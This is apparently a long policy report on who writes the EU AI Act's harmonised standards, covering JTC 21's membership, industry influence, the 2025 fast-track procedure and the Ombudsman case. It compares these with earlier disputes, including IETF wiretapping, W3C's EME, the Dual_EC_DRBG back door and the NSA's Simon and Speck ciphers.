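Bisconti and Galisai rely on sector standards to supply the missing limits. A clinical standard, for example, could specify how often a triage system must detect an illness and require its confidence estimates to be reliable for every demographic group. This is plausible in medicine, where regulators and doctors have long experience of judging tests. It is less plausible in hiring or lending, where employers and banks would have to agree with job seekers and borrowers on how to distribute the system's errors. Their paper proposes the scheme but reports no trial in which separate assessors applied it to the same system.

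### Which values became measurable

The values in these documents have had three different fates.

| What happened | Examples | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Became measurable | Accuracy on a defined task, record-keeping, explanations to users under IEEE 7001 | A test score, the contents of a log, whether a feature exists |
| Became paperwork | Fairness between groups, acceptable risk, the involvement of affected people | Whether the organisation made a choice, justified it and kept to it |
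| Left out | Whether anyone should build the system, how to share risk between road users, when using sensitive data is "strictly necessary" | Nothing |

For the measurable values, people broadly agree on what a failure looks like, and an assessor can observe it in the product. Nobody defends a log that omits the time of an error, so an international committee could draft a standard on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, without first settling a moral dispute. Accuracy is only partly settled. ETUC describes a document on language software that specifies quantitative measures and how to apply them, but someone still has to decide what score is good enough.

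Human oversight could fall in either of the first two rows. A standard could require a provider to describe how staff can overrule the system, which would be paperwork. The JRC researchers want drafters to define how to test whether oversight works, with human participants where necessary. For example, a laboratory could give loan officers 100 recommendations, ten of them plainly wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones they overrule. This test would provide far more information about the product than a written procedure, but the drafters would have to decide whether catching seven out of ten is enough.

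Fairness would move to the first row if a legislature or regulator chose a measure and a limit for a particular use, such as consumer loans. The values in the last row are harder to move, because a test needs a product to examine and some of these objections are to the product existing at all. Human control of weapons is even harder for the European drafts to address, because the AI Act does not cover military systems.

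## Who writes the standards and whose agreement counts

If a European standard tells banks how to choose a fairness measure, the experts who wrote it help decide who gets a loan. For the AI Act, those experts sit on a committee called JTC 21, and outsiders cannot look up who they are. The committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each person but not who employs them, and a code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another's identity and affiliation. Two groups have tried to count the members by background, and they reached opposite conclusions about which background is in the majority.

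### Two counts, two majorities

The first count comes from *Bias baked in*, published by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory in January 2025. The group identified 143 people by searching LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", then adding people described as members in others' posts and a few more from conference profiles and similar pages.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
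| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies make up 55 per cent of the experts identified. But the European Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200, so the search missed at least 57 of them, and Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm the membership of everyone who claimed it. The group sees no reason to think that self-reporting skewed the result, but this is doubtful because consultants who sell advice on the AI Act, unlike civil servants, have a commercial reason to advertise a seat on the committee.

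The second count comes from JTC 21 itself, whose task group on inclusiveness sent the members a questionnaire in March 2025. The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman that, according to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. But ETUC, which leads the task group, reports 146 responses from 195 eligible people and says it cannot fully guarantee that they are representative. If 74 of the 146 respondents belonged to the Commission's four categories, the smallest number that makes a majority, the true share among all 195 could be anywhere between 38 and 63 per cent, depending on who the other 49 people were.

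The two results may not conflict. Much depends on whether a self-employed consultant counts as a business or as an "independent". If the 29 people in the last row of the table all belong to the Commission's categories, only seven of the 24 consultants would have to call themselves independent to reverse the majority.

The European Commission has taken both positions. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". It had no official figures at that point, so the questionnaire is probably better evidence. The membership may not have changed in between.

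Neither count shows that a few technology giants hold most of the seats. Corporate Europe Observatory identified four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google, together about a tenth of the 143. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms. The questionnaire also doesn't show that the people affected by AI are well represented, because the Commission's majority combines campaigners with civil servants and professors, and a computer science professor does not represent rejected job applicants.

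### From seats to influence

Counting the experts shows only roughly who influences a standard, because experts don't vote on it. In a working group they argue until the convenor, who runs the group, finds a consensus, and only national bodies vote on the draft. Many members also do very little. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty of its members keep track of the work and at most five write the standards.

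A multinational can join the standards body of every country where it has a branch, pay each membership fee and place an employee in each delegation. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, saw an expert from one company defend a comment by a colleague in another country's delegation. An anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to "all have the same line manager". A convenor who doesn't know that the delegates share an employer could easily mistake one firm's opinion for broad agreement.

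Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, thinks a company can win most arguments before the European meeting starts. He would have it send its best people to the German and French committees and repeat the same position everywhere else. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the places on each of the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A delegation's head must present the position the national committee agreed, but someone with the time to lead a committee usually has a good deal of say in it.

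Many national standards bodies make little effort to include small firms, societal groups or academics. In the High-Level Forum on Standardisation's *Annexes survey results* (2024), eight of 14 EU member states reported having no office or contact person to help these groups take part in national standards work.

Consultants' interests are harder to identify than employees'. Participants at a JTC 21 meeting hear an expert's name and country, but consultants do not have to disclose who is paying them. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people on the committee. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suggested that large firms hire consultants to sit on national bodies in countries where the firms have no office. The sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check the claim while the consultants' clients remain secret.

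Companies can also influence a standard by supplying its first draft. A working group often begins with no text and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on bias testing can submit it straight away, and everyone else then proposes changes to the company's text. As Shrishak points out, the closer the finished standard stays to that policy, the easier it is for the company to comply.

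Standards committees sometimes start from text that ISO and IEC have already written. More than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO/IEC texts, and company employees had edited six of the seven texts for which Corporate Europe Observatory found a named editor. But the best-documented attempt to use such a text failed. According to an expert who sits on both committees, large American firms pushed hard for ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited, to become the AI Act's quality management standard. The experts eventually agreed to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary, and the Commission ruled it unsuitable. The argument delayed the work by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that the delay was deliberate.

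Taking part also requires money and time. Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels, and one expert from a non-profit organisation needed nine months to get access to the documents. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 when the investigation appeared, agreed that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups, even when those groups "mobilise everything they can".

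Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its account draws on interviews with little more than ten people, several of them anonymous. But named participants from different organisations describe the same methods, and the chair confirmed the gap in resources. None of them identified a specific clause in a European standard that a company weakened. To find one, a researcher would need the drafts, comments and minutes, which CEN and CENELEC keep confidential.

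### ISO/IEC and the IEEE

People who attend both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that JTC 21 is diverse compared with SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, where they say almost everyone comes from a large technology company. This can't be checked against recent figures, because the newest the group could find come from a 2004 study of ISO standards. In that study, industry and consultants made up half the participants, academics less than a tenth and non-governmental organisations 3 per cent.

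Chinese influence is easier to see in leadership posts than in the number of participants. In January 2025 a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, a post that includes judging which opposition is "sustained". Employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. In JTC 21, Corporate Europe Observatory found only four current employees of Chinese companies, all from Huawei. When the EU chose who would write the AI Act standards, it reportedly left out ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, because American and Chinese firms had come to dominate it.

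The definition of risk suggests that the choice of committee can matter. ISO/IEC's definition would have let companies weigh risks to people's rights against "opportunity and profit", in the words of the expert who sits on both SC 42 and JTC 21. The expert said nobody challenged it in SC 42 until members of JTC 21 had to apply it to a law. JTC 21 had different members, but it also had to satisfy the AI Act and had Commission officials in the room, so its membership may not explain the challenge.

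In ISO, each national body that participates in a committee has one vote, so a participating country in the Global South has the same vote as China or the United States. But a national body that cannot afford to send experts to years of meetings votes on texts that other people wrote. Countries in the Global South have no vote in JTC 21. ETUC counted around 200 registered participants from 22 European countries at the committee's November 2025 plenary, and the only observers it lists from elsewhere came from Japan and Canada. A Kenyan company that wants to sell hiring software in Europe will still have to follow the committee's standards or prove its compliance some other way.

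The IEEE has rules that address part of the problem. IEEE SA's bylaws require participants to disclose their affiliation, which includes anyone who pays for them to take part, so a consultant has to name the client. The IEEE also limits any one interest category to a third of a balloting group. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, company employees in JTC 21 would exceed that limit, although an IEEE ballot would probably divide them into producers and users, which would keep them within it. Neither rule brings in people who don't have time to take part, such as an engineer in Nairobi whose employer will not pay for the hours.

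### Grants and posts

EU law gives four kinds of interest a right to take part in European standards work, and the EU pays one organisation to represent each. The European Commission gives these average yearly grants, which cover all of a group's standards work and not only AI:

| Group | Represents | Average yearly grant | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
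| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group and co-chairs the inclusiveness task group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Follows the work but seems to take little part in technical discussions |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness task group and is active in several working groups |

None of the four has a vote. CEN and CENELEC's *Training for newly appointed TB Officers* (2024), a set of slides, says they have a "right of opinion" and a presence at every step. The slides also describe some of ECOS's experience outside AI. In one case, industry invited the group in from the start, and the standard took a year from proposal to publication. In another, collaboration with a "conservative sector" was difficult and the work ran late. So including outsiders doesn't have to slow a committee down, at least when the companies want them there.

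A leadership post can give an organisation more influence than a vote. SBS leads a working group, which puts it in a good position to influence three of the most important AI Act standards. But SBS represents businesses, although ETUC lists it under civil society. A small firm that makes recruitment software may fear the large American companies and still share their interest in a standard that is cheap to follow.

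Other non-profit organisations take part without this status, including 5Rights, a children's rights group, and Equinet, a network of national equality bodies. Some, such as SaferAI, attend as members of a national delegation, which gives them a way to influence a vote. The Commission says that clearly more societal groups take part here than in standards work for other product safety laws. It also concedes that the four funded groups still struggle with long procedures, the cost of attending and weak participation at national level. These four groups have no automatic right to attend at ISO and IEC.

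### The case for industry's role

The European Commission defends the companies' presence on the grounds that turning a legal duty into a technical specification takes people who build the technology, and that companies are the main users of the specification because they want the presumption of conformity. A committee without them could easily write a test that no laboratory can run.

This argument is convincing for test methods, and it justifies companies taking part. It does not justify letting them outnumber the people whom the systems judge, especially in decisions about how many wrongful refusals to tolerate. It also does not justify secrecy about who employs whom, because disclosing that an engineer works for Microsoft does not make the engineer less expert.

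Industry also predictably prefers looser standards than the law calls for. Hallensleben told Corporate Europe Observatory that many stakeholders "prefer standards that focus on best practice rather than enforceable requirements". Companies can have good reasons for this, since a rigid rule may suit one product but not another. But only requirements help a provider gain the presumption of conformity.

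### The October 2025 short cut

In April 2025 CEN and CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would run into 2026, partly to "ensure consensus from the European stakeholders". Six months later they decided to proceed with less consensus. At a meeting on 14–16 October, their technical boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). The working groups, which normally write the text, would receive the finished drafts "for information and final comments".

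The boards also shortened the last stage. If the national bodies approve a draft at the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC can publish it without a formal vote. The experts then address any comments from the enquiry in the next version.

The leaders of several of the AI standards projects protested in a letter that handing drafts to handpicked experts broke CEN and CENELEC's own rules and the core principles of standardisation (MLex, *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*, 2025). The two bodies called the measures exceptional and temporary, and pointed out that anyone could still comment during the enquiry. The Commission supported them.

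The objection is more serious for drafts on bias than for drafts on logging. A small group of competent engineers could probably finish a text on logging without harming anybody. But the fast-tracked drafts also cover datasets and bias, according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). If a draft on bias is late partly because people disagree about what counts as unfair, a small group can finish it quickly only by deciding for the rest or by leaving the question out. Putting off comments carries a similar risk, because companies could rely on a flawed text until the next version appears, even if a consumer group pointed out the flaw during the enquiry.

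In practice, the working groups seem to have kept more of a role than the announcement implied. ETUC reports that in January 2026 they were still going through members' requests to reconsider changes to the two drafts on trustworthiness, and a three-day workshop in Delft reviewed the drafts on datasets and bias. Drafts can also fail at the enquiry vote, as EN 18286 did that same month.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

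After its investigation, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission in May 2025 for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of the working group that SBS leads. On 16 July, before it had an answer, it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Commission replied in August that it held no such documents.

Corporate Europe Observatory based its complaint on the court rulings that treat harmonised standards as part of EU law. It argued that if the standards are law, the public should know who writes them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. It modelled these demands on the rules that already govern the Commission's own expert groups.

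Anjinho, the Ombudsman, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission rejected the conflict-of-interest rule for its own expert groups as a model. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and under that rule no company that provides AI systems could send anyone to JTC 21. This is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest but not to disclosing them. On disclosure, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. The two bodies earn money by selling standards, and it is hard to see how a list of participants' employers would reduce sales.

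The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitors the committee but said significant questions about transparency remained (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, letter of 30 April 2026). The Court of Justice had not ruled on access to minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

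The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, and accepted that the Commission was working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged it to use "the means at its disposal" to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent. The Ombudsman's news release two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), opened with that request rather than the finding in the Commission's favour.

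The Ombudsman did not find that the Commission had done anything wrong, but she gave some support to Corporate Europe Observatory's main demand. The practical effect may be small, because her suggestions are not binding and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside her remit.

The Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation with further requirements on transparency and inclusiveness, which Parliament and the member states still have to agree to. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) explains the proposal for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open-source software. Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw would go further. They argue in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* that the Commission should take charge and issue common specifications where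 a digital product attracts significant political disagreement. A public institution would then make the choices, but its officials would still need advice from engineers, many of whom work for the companies that the rules are meant to constrain.

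## How standards bodies handled earlier disputes over values and military influence

Standards committees argued over values and powerful participants long before CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21. Five disputes between 1999 and 2018 are documented well enough to follow from start to finish. They are not a representative sample, because committees leave few records of disputes they settle quietly.

### A guide to social responsibility that nobody can certify

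ISO mostly standardises things on which companies gain by cooperating. In *ISO 26000 new standard for human rights*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, a non-profit representative recalls that social responsibility was a departure from this when the idea came up in 2002. The term covers how an organisation treats its workers, customers and surroundings. Employers and unions have fought over parts of that subject for more than a century, so ISO could hardly leave the standard to engineers from the companies that took part.

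It built the working group around six interests instead: industry, government, labour, consumers, non-governmental organisations, and a mixed group that included researchers and service providers. Each national body could send up to six experts, enough for one from each group, and each outside organisation could send two. ISO (2010) counted 436 experts and 195 observers from 94 countries in February 2010. The final count was 99 countries, 69 of them developing nations, according to an ISO announcement on the Dutch site Duurzaam Ondernemen.

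When ISO developed ISO 26000, its standard on social responsibility, the 42 outside organisations involved had no vote, according to ANSI's *ISO 26000 on social responsibility is approved for release* (2010). These included business and consumer associations. In February 2010 the draft received 79 per cent of the votes cast, above the 66 per cent it needed. Reuters Events' *After nearly a decade of wrangling* reported that some countries and business groups still opposed its content, wording and scope. The working group had dealt with more than 25,000 comments by May, when it approved the final draft. ISO published the standard later that year.

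ISO 26000 was probably easier to agree on because, by its own terms, it is "not intended or appropriate for certification purposes or regulatory or contractual use". A clothing brand can ask a factory for its ISO 9001 certificate, but there is no ISO 26000 certificate to ask for, so a factory owner who dislikes the advice on working hours loses no orders by ignoring it. EcoVadis' *The future International Standard ISO 26000, approved by 2/3 of countries* explained this to purchasing managers, and added that the working group had lowered its social and environmental demands to reach consensus with emerging countries. EcoVadis sells sustainability ratings of suppliers, so it benefits when buyers find the guide too weak, but its reading of the clause is correct.

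ISO (2013) reported that at least 60 countries had adopted ISO 26000 by about late 2012, and that a survey still found opinion split on whether to allow certification. When ISO's members reviewed the standard in 2014, 20 of the 29 that expressed a view voted to confirm it unchanged and none voted to withdraw it, according to *Review of ISO 26000*. National bodies evidently liked the guide, but these figures don't measure whether it changed practices such as factory working hours.

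### The IETF and wiretapping

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the protocols that carry data across the internet. It has no formal membership, and anyone can join a mailing list and take part in the discussion. In 1999 one of its working groups was designing a protocol for internet telephony when some participants asked whether it should include a way for the police to listen in. Telephone companies had long built such features, often because the law required it, and some telephone standards bodies had written them into their standards.

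The IETF's managers moved the question out of the working group and opened it to everyone. Close to 500 people subscribed to a new mailing list called Raven, and about a tenth of them posted. Twenty-nine people then spoke at a plenary meeting in Washington. Many had spoken against adding the features and very few strongly in favour, but when the chair asked for a show of hands, a sizable part of the audience abstained. A *Wired* report quoted in ICIR's *Papers on the history of interactions* described four months of "grim debate".

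In RFC 2804, the IETF (2000) declined to consider wiretapping requirements when writing its standards. It argued that wiretapping laws differ from country to country, so an international body is the wrong place to design for them. It also argued that a tap makes the system more complex because it has to work without alerting the people on the line, and that this complexity creates security holes that criminals can use as well as the police. The IETF thought existing network features already gave the police plenty of opportunity to tap unencrypted traffic.

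The policy also has a section titled "Why the IETF does not take a moral position", which says that participants had no clear consensus on whether wiretapping is wrong and that nobody can detect the morality of an act "on the wire". Its definition of wiretapping leaves out whether the tap is legal. Setting these questions aside let people who would never have agreed on the ethics support the same policy, including those who thought governments had no right to listen and those who supported the police but feared software bugs.

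When IETF managers opened the debate, they asked whether some other body or industry group would do the work, perhaps less securely, if the IETF refused. To some extent that happened. In October 2004 the network equipment maker Cisco published its design for lawful interception as RFC 3924, in the IETF's document series. Fred Baker, who co-wrote it, had chaired the IETF when it adopted the wiretapping policy, and he was still recommending the Cisco document on a network operators' mailing list the following year (Baker (2005), in *New Rules On Internet Wiretapping Challenged*). The IETF steering group attached a note explaining that such designs are "vendor-specific" and not a matter for IETF standards. Publishing the design was consistent with the policy, which had called for anyone building wiretapping tools to describe them openly. By refusing, the IETF withheld its endorsement and kept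 the feature out of its protocols, but police forces could still buy the equipment.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents showing the scale of the agency's surveillance. The IETF discussed the leaks at a plenary that November. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) recorded the participants' consensus that mass surveillance is an attack on privacy and that designers should make it more expensive or infeasible where possible.

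Farrell and Tschofenig define an "attack" as behaviour that subverts what the communicating parties intend, without their agreement. The term implies no moral judgement, and the motive is irrelevant. A spy agency, an advertising company and a thief can use the same technique, and a protocol cannot block one and let the others through. Anyone who writes an IETF specification must now be able to explain, if asked, whether mass surveillance is relevant to the design and how they took it into account.

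That is a procedural duty, like most of those in IEEE 7000, but it is easier to enforce because the people who ask are engineers who can check whether a protocol leaks data, and the steering group decides whether the IETF publishes the result. Farrell and Tschofenig acknowledge that the IETF does not control who uses its protocols or how, and they leave the legal and political side of surveillance to others.

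### Copy protection in the browser

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), whose members are organisations, writes the standards for web pages. In 2013 it began work on Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), a standard way for a web page to pass an encrypted film to the copy-protection software on the viewer's device. Companies such as Netflix, Google and Microsoft wanted it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and W3C member, objected that users, not film studios, should control their browsers.

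The dispute soon centered on Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which can make it illegal to get around copy protection even if the person doing it infringes no copyright. A researcher looking for security holes in the software or a volunteer adapting a film for blind viewers could be sued. EFF offered to drop its opposition to EME if members promised to use such laws only when they also had another ground to sue, such as copyright infringement, which would have left studios free to pursue pirates as before.

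W3C's leaders tried several times to get agreement on a promise of this kind and failed. The decision then fell to the consortium's director, Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web. In W3C's *On EME in HTML5* (2017), he argued that refusing to endorse EME would change nothing, because "W3C does not have any power to forbid anything". He predicted that browser makers would build the same thing outside the consortium, or studios would push viewers into apps that could spy on them more easily. A browser can at least isolate the copy-protection software from the rest of the computer, though he acknowledged that the EME specification does not define how well it must do so.

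A reader commenting on Berners-Lee's post quoted Zak Rogoff of the campaign Defective by Design, who called this a false choice. He argued that W3C could not abolish copy protection but could have weakened public support for it by refusing. Rogoff was in effect accusing W3C of legitimizing copy protection. The reply that vendors would go ahead anyway does not answer that charge, because if the standard made no difference to what vendors built, W3C's approval was a large part of what the standard offered them.

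W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* records how Berners-Lee ruled on seven groups of objections in July 2017. The specification's rules to protect users were scattered, so he had the editor gather them in one place. He agreed entirely with the complaint that encrypted films might be lost to future archives, but ruled it out of scope as a problem of copyright law. He overruled the request for a legal promise not to sue researchers because it came from a minority and members had approved the project without that condition. Companies instead received a recommendation not to sue.

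EFF appealed, arguing that W3C had never put the promise itself to the membership (EFF). Mercier (2017) announced for W3C that more than 5 per cent of members had backed the request, enough to force a vote. The members upheld the decision by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstentions. The Outline's *Battle for the web* put the membership at 463, so most members did not take part. Individual votes remained secret, which annoyed Cory Doctorow, EFF's representative (Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved In Secret* (2017)).

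W3C (2017) published the EME standard on 18 September, after the major browsers had already built it in. EFF resigned the same day. W3C's chief executive, Jeff Jaffe, wrote in *Reflections on the EME debate* that the web had been bound to face "conflicting values" and that the critics had improved the text on security, privacy and accessibility. They probably had, but they got nothing binding on the protection from lawsuits they had asked for.

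### A random number generator with a back door

The NSA, part of the US Department of Defense, protects the government's communications and breaks into other people's, and these two jobs conflict. American law requires the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency that writes federal cryptography standards, to consult the NSA. Companies and governments around the world use NIST's standards.

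One standard contained Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA designed. Encryption software uses such generators to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can decrypt the messages, as Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* explains.

Explaining the weakness takes only a little algebra. The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added together, and therefore multiplied by whole numbers. The generator also keeps a secret number, s. At each step it outputs most of the horizontal coordinate of sQ and uses the horizontal coordinate of sP as its next secret. Working out sP from sQ should be practically impossible.

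Suppose, however, that whoever chose the points arranged that P = dQ and kept the number d. That person sees the output, reconstructs sQ and multiplies it by d:

d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

The result gives the generator's next secret, and with it every later number. The generator leaves out 16 bits of each output, so the attacker has to try about 65,000 candidates, which takes a computer little work. Nobody else can tell from the points P and Q, which the NSA supplied, whether anyone has d.

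ISO adopted the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG in November 2005, according to *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*, a talk by the cryptographers Ashur and Luykx. NIST followed in June 2006, listing it as one of four approved generators. It was about a thousand times slower than the others and was included because the NSA wanted it. Cryptographers objected publicly in 2006 and 2007, but ANSI, ISO and NIST all kept it (Project Bullrun).

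NIST withdrew its support for the generator in April 2014, only after 2013 news reports based on Snowden's documents indicated that the NSA had planted a back door in it, according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014). NIST's outside advisers investigated and concluded that it had ignored the warnings because it had too few experts of its own in parts of cryptography and trusted the NSA too much (Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*). The critics had been right for years, but they had no vote on what NIST published.

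The advisers told NIST to hire more cryptographers and make its process more open. They accepted that it could keep seeking the NSA's advice, provided it could judge that advice for itself (Help Net Security's *NIST releases report on cryptography expertise*). Alan Grayson, a member of Congress, went further and proposed cutting off funds for consultation between the two agencies (Access Now). Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, find that the affair strengthened some governments' and companies' desire for their own standards, but that NIST won back the trust of researchers abroad. NIST had worked openly with those researchers for about fifteen years, and other bodies caught in a similar scandal may not have such a record.

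### Where the curve seeds came from

Another long-held suspicion about the NSA has recently become much weaker. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves that now help to secure much of the web. The NSA had produced each curve from a starting number, or seed, and did not explain how it had picked the seeds. Some people feared that it had tried seeds until it found a curve that it alone could break. The best available account was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had derived the seeds from a joke sentence about giving himself and a colleague a raise, and then forgotten the wording.

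Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) traced the seeds to a more mundane source, timestamps. In 1997 and 1998, someone had fed the current time into an ordinary random number generator and used the output as the seeds. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reproduced the published seeds with his own version of the program.

This left the NSA little room to cheat. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and Valsorda generously allows for 16 candidate curves from each starting time, so the agency could have chosen among roughly a billion curves. Two cryptographers had described a method for planting a weak curve, but it relied on 2⁷⁰ possibilities, about a trillion times as many. Valsorda could not explain why the NSA discarded around half of the valid seeds, but his estimate already allows for that.

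The discovery does not clear the NSA over Dual_EC. As Schneier (2023) had pointed out in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, the points P and Q are different constants from the curve seeds. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, also mentions the back door when he clears the curves. Most specialists already trusted the curves, but a short note on the method in 2000 would have prevented 26 years of speculation.

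### Simon and Speck

In June 2013, the month newspapers began publishing Snowden's documents, the NSA released two ciphers, Simon and Speck, for small devices with little computing power. Designers of a new cipher normally explain their choices and list the attacks they have tried, but the NSA did neither.

The following year the United States proposed both ciphers for an ISO/IEC standard. Tomer Ashur and Atul Luykx opposed the proposal as experts on the responsible working group, so their account gives one side, though much of it rests on recorded votes. Of the four countries that first responded in writing, the United States and Russia supported the proposal, and Germany and Norway opposed it. Two NSA employees who had helped design the ciphers became the project's editors, so they handled the objections to their own work.

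The Dual_EC random number generator came up at a 2015 meeting in Jaipur. Ashur and Luykx recall that the head of the American delegation, who had also worked on Dual_EC, said the US National Security Agency had apologised and it was time to move on. The exchange is not in the minutes.

National bodies voted on the draft three times:

| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
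| Mid-2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

The first ballot needed a two-thirds majority and failed by one vote, with 26 countries abstaining. The editors then promised an explanation of the design, and when it arrived, the experts checked its claims about the security margin. A cipher scrambles data in repeated rounds, and the margin is the share of rounds that the best known attack cannot reach. The NSA's designers put it at more than 25 per cent for every version. Using the designers' own figures, the experts found at most about 18 per cent for Speck and as little as 12.5 per cent for one version of Simon. The designers replied that the experts had misread them, and revised one of the figures.

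The second ballot passed the threshold, but the committee chose not to treat that as consensus because the opposition was still "sustained" under ISO/IEC's definition. The editors had refused to say whether the NSA knew of attacks that outside researchers had not found. After the third ballot, 16 countries met in Wuhan in April 2018 and voted on whether to continue. Eight voted to cancel the project, four voted for another draft and four abstained. The parent committee confirmed the cancellation.

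The working group said that confidence in the ciphers was too low for a standard, but that it was not judging their security or quality. Ashur said publicly that "spying agencies have no place in civilian standardization." Neal Ziring, the NSA's technical director for capabilities, defended the pair as "good block ciphers with solid security" (ECU, a page at East Carolina University, quotes both).

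Seven months later ISO published standards for both ciphers, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. The cryptographers had kept the NSA's ciphers out of the general standard for small devices, but the new standards cover radio-frequency identification tags, the small chips that shops and warehouses attach to goods, and came from another subcommittee, SC 31, which deals with automatic identification. Its standard for Simon was still in force when ISO reviewed it in April 2024, according to the catalogue Genorma.

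### How the bodies avoided a moral verdict

None of these bodies formally declared a practice right or wrong. ISO took a stand on many values in ISO 26000 but made the standard unenforceable. The IETF treated wiretapping and surveillance as questions of security engineering. W3C referred the hardest objections to legislators, and the ISO/IEC committee rejected the NSA's ciphers for lack of information.

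Leaving the moral question open can be reasonable, because people who disagree about ethics can often agree on a decision, and a body that insists on agreed reasons may never reach one. But someone else then has to answer the question. Cisco decided how its interception equipment would work, the studios decided whether to sue researchers, and SC 31 decided about the ciphers. In each case, the people who had objected had less say in the later decision than in the original one.

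The way a body counted opposition also mattered a great deal. EME won 65 per cent of the yes and no votes, almost exactly the share that Simon and Speck received in their first ballot, yet EME passed and the ciphers failed. In ISO/IEC, supporters needed two-thirds to move forward, whereas at W3C the director had already decided in favour of EME and opponents needed to overturn his decision. EME would have fallen two votes short under a two-thirds rule and lost clearly under the IEEE's 75 per cent rule. The electorates were very different, so this does not show that ISO would have rejected EME, but it does show that a large minority can block a proposal in one body and fail to block it in another.

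Expert opposition failed to stop the NSA over Dual_EC but succeeded over Simon and Speck, and the two cases differ in several ways. Outsiders published a good argument against Dual_EC, but the agency that received it was free to ignore it. The experts who opposed Simon and Speck worked through national bodies that had votes. They also asked the NSA for an explanation it could have supplied, so each refusal strengthened their case. By then, everyone involved also knew about Dual_EC. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most, but it is hard to imagine the second result without the earlier scandal.

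### How far this carries over to AI

Cryptographers had an advantage that people who argue over fairness in AI lack, because a weak cipher endangers almost everyone who uses it, including the governments that vote on it. Germany and Norway therefore had their own reasons to resist. Biased hiring software mainly harms applicants, who have no national body of their own. A similar alliance against a large company would be harder to form and to see in JTC 21, where outsiders cannot look up who employs the experts.

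The demand for an explanation would also work well in standards for autonomous systems. A committee could refuse to consider any test method or error limit unless its author disclosed how they arrived at it and which failures they already knew about. This would be useful when a company supplies the first draft of a standard on bias, and the committee would not need to agree on what fairness is. The rule would not settle how large a gap between groups is acceptable, but it would make it harder for the company to slip in a figure that suits it.

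The drafters of harmonised standards for the AI Act cannot take the approach of ISO 26000, because a text that nobody can use for regulatory purposes cannot create a presumption of conformity. They have to write requirements or fail to deliver. ISO showed that a committee can be both huge and balanced, but it did so with a document that placed very little burden on its opponents. It is an open question whether a committee could keep that balance while writing a standard that companies must pay to meet, though the arguments within JTC 21 suggest that it would be much harder.

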